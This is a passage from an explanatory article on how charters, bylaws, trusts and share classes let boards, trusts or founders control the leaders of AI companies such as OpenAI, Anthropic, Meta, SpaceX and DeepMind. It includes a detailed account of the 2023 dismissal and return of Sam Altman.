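# How charters, bylaws and trusts can check the leaders of frontier AI companies

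## Which documents govern an AI company, and who can dismiss its chief executive

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company and who can replace them. In most large American companies, investors who hold voting shares elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Two of the companies that build the most advanced AI have changed this arrangement. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board at Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

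Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law limits what their private rules can do. Few people outside the industry paid attention to those rules until November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later.

### Why the founders wanted a check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME for a May 2024 article that markets handle many things well but that AI also has externalities, costs that fall on people outside the deal. He named models that act on their own, threats to national security and damage to the economy. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, said that a company gains by having the best model on the market early, while its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it. The founders did not want commercial pressure to push them to release a model they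 were unsure about.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust, also report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders thought outside laws and norms did not yet restrain AI companies as they restrain makers of other powerful technologies. The founders also believed that only a commercially successful company could lead on safety, so they needed investors but did not want them to have final control.

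Sam Altman helped design the structure that let OpenAI's directors dismiss him, according to TIME. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast the votes of a special founders' share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (September 2026) contrasted this arrangement with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Anthropic's founders argue against rule by one person, but they keep a majority of the general vote for themselves, and the company's filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026) that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they hold that share.

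*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives a more general account of why good intentions wear away in companies, drawn from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid doing harm, and a bidder who plans to drop this restraint offers its shareholders a higher price. Each small shareholder knows that a few shares will not settle the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who foresee such a bid abandon the restraint to keep their seats. Many also believe that the law obliges them to maximize share value. Hart and Zingales's remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders: binding clauses in the company's founding document, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards built like those of charitable foundations.

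The chapter argues that these remedies target the wrong people. Employees who own equity and the technology giants that supply money and computing power also want profits, and an AI company can hardly do without either. Rules about stockholders' votes do not reduce that pressure. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, went further in an article that TIME quotes, arguing that self-regulation would end up unenforceable without outside oversight and that governments had to take part.

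### The legal forms

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to look after other people's affairs loyally and carefully. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website. A director who steers a large order to a firm she secretly owns breaches the duty of loyalty. Trustees also owe fiduciary duties.

A *share class* is a group of shares with identical rights. Anthropic's public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each, while Founder LLC, a company of the founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Class A holders together therefore have 49.9%, as the Financial Express explained in *Anthropic IPO* (November 2026).

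A *nonprofit corporation* has no owners and must spend its money on its stated purpose. In Delaware it is usually a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large part of a business, OpenAI Group. Its stake was 26% when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. This form gives Anthropic's directors legal freedom to delay a profitable model for more safety tests but does not oblige them to, and Israel called it "a flexibility, not a mandate". Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors who balance these interests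 meet their duty to stockholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. They owe no separate duty to the public.

A *purpose trust* has a goal and needs no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries are the named people for whom the trustees hold property, and they can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Delaware's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, makes purpose trusts valid and provides for an "enforcer", whose job is to hold the trustees to the purpose. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust. Its goal, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

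### The order of the documents

Every Delaware corporation is subject to the state statute, which ranks above all of the company's own documents. The certificate of incorporation ranks next. Founders create the company by filing it with the state, and it sets the share classes and their votes. Bylaws, the internal rules on meetings, votes and officers, rank below the certificate, and a bylaw that conflicts with the certificate or the statute has no force. Agreements with investors and trust agreements bind the people who sign them and cannot override the certificate. Published principles rank last because they have no legal form of their own.

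| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | The state legislature | The legislature | Yes |
| Certificate of incorporation | The founders | Normally the board and the stockholders together | Yes, from the state |
| Bylaws | The founders or first directors | The stockholders, and also the board if the certificate allows it | Often not at a private company; yes at a listed one |
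| Stockholder and investor agreements | The company and the investors who sign | The signatories, on the terms they agreed | Rarely at a private company; a listed one must file the important ones |
| Trust agreement | The trust's creators and trustees | Whoever the agreement names | Only if someone publishes or files it |
| Published principles | The company | The company, whenever it likes | Yes |

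The certificate of incorporation is the first document to read. The Delaware Code lets it contain almost any rule about the powers of directors and stockholders that state law does not forbid. It can require a larger majority for a given decision than the statute does, which makes it the natural place for a founder to entrench a check. Anyone can request a copy. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on the company's certificate and its past versions, obtained from the State of Delaware. Willison (2026) compared copies from the same source and noticed that the company had amended its stated purpose, from developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in 2021 to "the long term benefit of humanity" in later versions.

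A company's certificate does not always contain all the rules that govern it. Delaware allows a clause to depend on outside facts, including a decision by another person or body, if the certificate makes clear how those facts affect the clause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong writer loops, found a related case in which the certificate took its definition of "Founders" from a separate voting agreement. On 7 October 2026, shortly before the company published its prospectus, that agreement, the trust agreement and the agreement on investors' rights were all private. An outsider could see which shares elected which directors, but not what the Trust had promised other parties about using its votes.

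Nonprofits file public documents with the tax authorities every year, as Willison points out, but public benefit corporations (PBCs) have no such duty. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Bylaws are easier to change than a certificate of incorporation. Once a company has sold stock, its voting stockholders can rewrite the bylaws. The certificate can give the board the same power, but the stockholders keep it too. A check that exists only in the bylaws is therefore weaker than one in the certificate.

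American lawyers often call the certificate of incorporation the corporate charter, but the OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. Amodei, who then worked there, wrote most of it, according to TIME. It commits the company to pursue the safe development of powerful AI, but it creates no shares and gives nobody a vote, and OpenAI can revise it without asking its stockholders. Its promises have legal force only where a binding document, such as a certificate or a contract, includes them. OpenAI has made binding promises in its 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

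### From the voters to the chief executive

Dismissing a chief executive normally takes a chain of decisions, and it starts with the people who vote for directors. By default all voting stockholders do this together, but the certificate can give one share class the right to elect one director or several. The Trust holds such a class at Anthropic, Class T stock. The OpenAI Foundation uses OpenAI's Class N stock in the same way. (Anthropic has a Class N too, for business partners, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

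Those who elect directors can usually remove them. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause. If one class of shares elected the director, only that class votes on a removal without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, where directors' terms end in different years. Stockholders can remove those directors only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

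The directors appoint the officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, who run the company day to day. The directors can also dismiss them under whatever procedure the bylaws or the board set. Stockholders do not manage the business, even though they may feel that they own it, a point the law textbook on Open Casebook covers at some length.

Unless the certificate or bylaws set other numbers, a majority of all directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. Directors can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block this by refusing to sign.

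In early October 2026, before its stock market listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, according to loops. The Trust had the right to elect four directors, common stockholders two (Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president), and preferred stockholders one. With every seat filled and every director present, the Trust's four could have dismissed Amodei as chief executive on their own. But one of their seats was vacant, so a full meeting could have split three to three. The certificate let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, and a vote on his own job looks like a clear conflict. Without a tie-breaking vote, the motion would have failed.

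A successful vote would still have left Amodei on the board. Directors can dismiss an officer, but only the voters who elected a director can remove that director, and the Trust did not elect Amodei. Since the listing, the founders' Class F share has held a majority of the votes in elections for the seats that the Trust does not control.

### Four powers an outsider may hold

A nonprofit or trust outside a company's management can hold four different powers over the company, and journalists often fail to distinguish them.

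At both companies, the outside body's main power is choosing directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. The Trust elects a majority of its company's directors and can remove only those. This power works slowly and indirectly. If directors refuse to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation or the Trust has to find new ones and hope they decide differently, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to whoever picked them.

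Delaware law leaves room for people outside the board to dismiss executives directly, since a company's certificate of incorporation can give them board powers. Anthropic did not give its Trust this power, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (October 2026), which drew on the company's filing. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. OpenAI likewise describes the Foundation's power as a power over directors.

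The power to *approve a particular decision* lets a body block one thing the executives want to do without removing them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require a halt to a model's release. In a dispute about a single product, this is much more precise than replacing a board, but it works only if the committee learns of the problem in time.

*Being told in advance* is the weakest of the four, because notice alone can't block an action. The Trust has a right to notice of certain major actions. Examples that loops found in the certificate include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. This right is useful mainly to a body that also chooses directors, because those directors can act before the deal closes.

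### Boards that elect their own successors

This leaves open who chooses the outsider. Investors who elect a board can vote the directors out, and a buyer who acquires enough shares can replace them all. Many nonprofits have no such voters, so the remaining directors fill any vacant seat, as is common at nonprofit hospitals. Under Delaware's statute, a nonstock corporation is supposed to have members, but if its documents do not define them, the members are whoever has the right to vote for the governing body. If the directors elect the board, they are therefore also the members.

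Founders who fear market pressure want such a board because nobody can buy a seat on it. But outsiders also can't vote out a careless or captured board, so only courts and public officials can correct it. The board's character also depends heavily on its first members. Anthropic chose the Trust's original trustees, and the serving trustees have since chosen new ones for one-year terms. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone, so the people being supervised can comment on the choice of supervisors but can't vote on it.

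At OpenAI the two kinds of board overlap. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the company, but in October 2025 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. In 2026 the Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. Most of the people who can replace the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves, including Altman, who sits on both boards.

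## AI companies where a founder or parent company keeps control

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, stockholders elect the directors, as at an ordinary company. No trust or nonprofit chooses any of them. But some shares carry ten votes each, and the founders own most of those shares. At Meta and SpaceX the founder is also the chief executive, so he decides who sits on the board that supervises him.

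### How a minority of the shares can carry most of the votes

In a dual-class structure, the company usually sells Class A shares, with one vote each, to the public, and the founder keeps Class B shares, with ten votes each. If a company has 100 shares and the founder owns ten, all of them Class B, the founder casts 100 votes and everyone else together casts 90. The founder then has 52.6% of the votes while owning 10% of the company.

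Suppose the founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then holds 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes, which is a majority when *f* is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controlled about 13.5% of the company's shares but 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He controlled some of the 2,196 million Class A shares and nearly all of the 342 million Class B shares, which carry more votes each. The investment firm BlackRock, by its last report, held almost half as many shares as Zuckerberg but had only 2.8% of the votes.

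Meta's board could still dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, because his extra votes count only in stockholder elections. But all the directors stand for election every year, so he could replace those who had opposed him with others who would reappoint him, and the directors know this before they vote. Eleven of the twelve nominees in 2026 counted as independent of the company, yet Zuckerberg's votes decided whether they kept their seats.

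A founder's voting power normally shrinks when a company issues new shares to raise money or pay its staff. Alphabet, the parent of Google, avoids this by issuing a third class of shares, Class C, which has no vote. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), its employee stock plans use only Class C shares, and in 2026 the board asked stockholders to approve another 200 million of them.

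### Who holds the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

| Company | Founders' votes | As of | Chief executive | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | 1 April 2026 | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Larry Page, 27.4%; Sergey Brin, 25.3% | 6 April 2026 | Sundar Pichai | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they vote together |
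| SpaceX | Elon Musk, about 82.4% | Expected after the June 2026 share sale | Musk | The Class B stockholders, among whom Musk has a majority |

Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board but no longer run the company. They own about 11% of the shares that carry votes. Neither has a majority of the votes alone, but together they could replace any directors who wanted to keep Pichai, the chief executive, if they lost confidence in him. Pichai has far less than 1% of the vote, too little to protect himself. He is therefore easier to remove than Meta's chief executive, although the public investors can't remove him without the support of at least one of the founders.

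SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI company xAI on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The voting figure in the table comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated 3 June. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk held 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, based on an earlier count.

Musk's control goes further than Zuckerberg's in two ways. The Class B holders, voting on their own, elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up to a whole number, and they keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could therefore sell much of his stock and still choose most of the board, provided he kept more than half of the remaining Class B shares, whereas Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough stock.

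SpaceX also differs from Meta in who can remove its founder. Meta's directors could dismiss the founder if they were willing to lose their seats afterwards. But under SpaceX's certificate of formation, the Texas equivalent of a certificate of incorporation, only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, called the clause "not common" in Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, and said controlling stockholders usually rely on their power to replace the board.

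### What an outside stockholder can do

Outside stockholders can vote, submit proposals, sue and sell their shares. At Meta, they put ten proposals on the ballot for the annual meeting of 27 May 2026. One concerned the dual-class structure, and another asked the company to publish voting results separately for each share class, which would have shown how investors other than Zuckerberg voted. The board opposed all ten.

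Proposals of this kind are requests, so even if a majority voted for one, the board would decide what to do next. The proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks the board to take all practicable steps toward one vote per share, and suggests a phase-out within seven years or another period the board can justify. The proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* has nearly the same wording.

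At these companies, a stockholder proposal can't win a majority unless the founder agrees. Holders of 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in Meta's May meeting, in person or by proxy (Meta, 2026). If Zuckerberg still had the shares he held in April, he could have outvoted all the other participants by nearly two to one. At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June, all ten stockholder proposals failed. These votes can embarrass a board or show it what large funds think, but they can't force a founder to do anything.

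SpaceX makes it difficult even to submit a stockholder proposal. Its bylaws require a proposer to have held at least 3% of the voting shares, alone or in a group, for at least six months. A 3% stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The proposer must also solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power, which is impossible without approaching Musk. Stockholders can nominate directors without meeting these conditions, but Musk has enough votes to fill every seat.

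The same 3% threshold applies to derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf. Texas has allowed listed companies to set such a threshold since 2025, and a federal district court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company. SpaceX's bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials and send most disputes to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to arbitration. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may refuse to enforce some of these provisions.

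In TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton said that until a few years ago, Delaware courts were increasingly scrutinizing companies with a controlling stockholder. A founder could have extra votes but had to accept more oversight from judges, which gave investors more protection in return for their weak votes. Lipton expects that most stockholder lawsuits at SpaceX will never happen.

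Stock exchange rules are also weaker for companies with a controlling shareholder. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, as well as independent committees to choose board nominees and set executives' pay. It exempts any company where one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors from these rules. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Investors who object to these arrangements can sell their shares, but the founder stays in control.

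### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

A parent company's control is simpler than that of a founder with extra votes, because the parent owns the business and can appoint its managers directly. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and then covered its large losses. DeepMind's senior managers spent years after the purchase asking for more independence, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. They wanted a separate legal structure for their most sensitive research.

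The managers proposed several options, including a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a company partly outside Google, and a legal form that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). DeepMind's founders thought that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, and Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. An ethics board was to review DeepMind's work, but Google executives held most of the board's seats.

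The founders had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company. Either option required Google to give up control it had paid for while it was paying the laboratory's bills. OpenAI, by contrast, started as a nonprofit, so Microsoft and the other investors put in their money under rules that already existed.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had led the laboratory until then, stepped aside to become chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu doesn't have the title of chief executive and that employees saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California.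 Neither account suggests that Hassabis was forced out. Still, the new reporting line puts the laboratory more directly under Alphabet's chief executive, although its founders had asked for more independence.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

For a time, Musk's xAI accepted a formal duty to the public. The company was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. Musk set it up as a public benefit corporation, as CNBC reported in a passage reproduced in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*. On paper, Nevada requires more of such companies than Delaware does. They must get a yearly outside assessment of their effect on society and publish a report on it, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

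xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to the state records that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. The company made no announcement, and a year later even Musk's own lawyer seemed not to know. In May 2025 he still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court papers, according to a news video on Dailymotion. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the filings. It accused xAI of using the status for publicity, and the same video reports that xAI never published an impact report.

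Public benefit status doesn't by itself give an outsider a vote or a veto, so xAI could drop its commitment without the public noticing. If an outside body had held the right to approve such a change, xAI would at least have had to tell that body about it.

### The case for and against founder control

Meta's board defends the dual-class structure by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Zuckerberg can keep funding such projects, and the computing power AI needs, without worrying that impatient investors will replace him.

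The same protection could in principle serve safety, and Hart and Zingales include unequal voting rights among their remedies. A founder with a majority of the votes can reject a takeover bidder who plans to drop a costly restraint, and can delay a profitable model even if every fund that owns stock objects. The founder can also act quickly, without first persuading a board, and everyone knows who made the decision.

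That clear responsibility is worth much less if nobody can act on it. If Musk makes a terrible decision about an AI model, nobody else has enough votes to dismiss him for it. Extra votes protect a founder's choices, whether careful or reckless, and any later changes of mind. They remove the investors' check on the chief executive without replacing it.

Large investors object to unequal voting rights mainly on financial grounds. In a June letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors said that unequal votes tend to entrench managers and reduce a company's value over the longer term (CII, 2026). It wants extra votes to expire seven years after a listing unless each class of stockholders votes to keep them. A growing number of dual-class companies have adopted such limits, but SpaceX has not. A time limit looks like a reasonable compromise for investors, since a founder would have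 some years to pursue an unpopular plan before needing other stockholders' support. It would do less for the public, because power would pass to stockholders who also want profits.

In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before he would build it into a leader in AI and robotics. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes his explanation: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned." He has more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX.

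Founder control also depends on the founder staying. SpaceX told investors that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another holder could gain the power to elect and remove most of the board. The shares generally lose their extra votes when transferred, but some transfers within a family are exempt, so a relative whom neither the directors nor the public investors chose could inherit control of the company and its AI.

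## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can replace any director who opposes him. By contrast, from 2019 OpenAI had a board that no investor could vote out and that had full power over the chief executive. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

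### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that depended on donations. In August 2017 its software beat an elite human player at an international video game competition. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later chief scientist, testified that this win made the founders realize they would "need a big computer" to go further, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9 Microsoft, OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Donations could not pay for one. In March 2019 the nonprofit announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give equity to its staff.

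OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, but the first cap was too high to limit returns soon. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that, at the same multiple, Microsoft's $13 billion could have returned $1.3 trillion before the limit applied.

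The nonprofit's control mattered more than the cap. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and have little say. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the nonprofit owned a company that was OpenAI LP's general partner. The same company managed another subsidiary, so Microsoft could not choose that subsidiary's managers even though it owned 49% of it.

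Investors and employees also accepted unusual terms in writing. A large purple box at the top of their paperwork warned that the partnership might never make a profit and that its duty to OpenAI's mission came first. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The operating agreement for Microsoft's subsidiary advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI created the duty to put the mission first by contract, in that agreement.

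### The board's power on paper

The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so no stockholder or takeover bidder could replace them. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purposes, so they could make a decision they believed in good faith served those purposes, even at great cost to investors.

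OpenAI had given people with no stake in its profits a stronger power to remove its leaders than any other AI company had. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves, whereas Anthropic's Trust can only elect directors. Microsoft had a contractual right to take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of OpenAI's technology, but it had no seat on the board.

The board still depended on the chief executive for information. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said in video testimony that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But she said the structure needed the organization's leaders to keep the directors informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

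### The six directors and the memo

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six in November 2023.

| Director | Position | Vote on removing Altman | After the reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Off the board until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | None | Back as president, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | For | Left the board |
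| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director, technology entrepreneur | For | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Outside director, AI policy researcher | For | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director, technology entrepreneur | For | Left the board |

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025. He thought it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons, which gave Sutskever and the three outside directors four of the six seats.

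Sutskever discussed his concerns with the outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He withheld it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions go away.

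Replacing one director could have ended the majority. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. He discussed her departure from the board with Altman and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three.

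### From 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors voted unanimously to remove Altman as chief executive and from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would be interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but let him stay on as president. He resigned within hours.

In its announcement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). It said this had hindered its work and that the directors had lost confidence in him, but it did not say what he had concealed. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning.

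By Saturday 18 November, Microsoft was working on a plan to hire OpenAI's leading executives and much of its staff, according to Nadella's testimony, as reported by The American Bazaar. OpenAI's directors were considering a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend but did not know which side had made contact first. He opposed the merger, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

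OpenAI's executives spent the weekend trying to persuade the directors to resign. Instead, within two days of appointing Murati, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Amazon's streaming service Twitch.

On Monday 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter demanding that it resign and saying they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (Fortune, 2023). They also complained that the board had acted against the company's interests by replacing Murati, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

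Early reports said about 500 employees had signed. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 had, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Gulf News reported that Murati and Sutskever were among them. Sutskever had earlier voted with the three directors who were still holding out against the staff.

Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell some of their shares to outside investors without waiting for a stock market listing. After the dismissal, investors were pulling out and considering valuing the company's equity at zero.

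On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce chief executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman did not immediately regain his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns.

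Jurors in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new board members, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The old board had been free to overrule both the investor and the chief executive, who were now discussing who should supervise the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

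### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not their report.

WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and reasons. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors had not caused the dismissal. The directors had expected it to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the directors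 acted in good faith.

The lawyers criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without notifying important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer the concerns. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That wording leaves open the possibility that a reasonable board could have dismissed him. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman, restored him to his board seat and appointed three new directors.

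The summary is useful evidence because it includes findings in the old directors' favor that the new board had no obvious reason to invent. But outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached those findings. The new directors owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and they chose what to publish. When asked, Sutskever said he did not doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he felt unable to judge the investigation.

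### What the directors and executives said under oath

Toner testified that no single event had led to the decision. She described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and attributed repeated crises to Altman's behavior.

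Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes recorded testimony in which Murati, who was part of OpenAI's management, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Her account supports the memo but isn't independent of it, since she had supplied most of its screenshots. Although she had complained about Altman, she signed the letter demanding the resignation of the board that acted on her complaints.

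Sutskever still held that his memo reflected his view at the time, but he conceded that much of it was second-hand. For a passage on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had needed a safety review, he had relied on Murati's account and had not spoken to the company lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. When OpenAI's attorney asked why he had not contacted several other people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but he also ran a competing company.

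Altman denied the central accusation, telling the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and speaking of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticized how the directors had handled his removal. Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", said he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and suspected that there might have been some jealousies.

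KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk lost the case. The jury considered his claims about OpenAI's change of purpose, not whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### Why a valid vote did not hold

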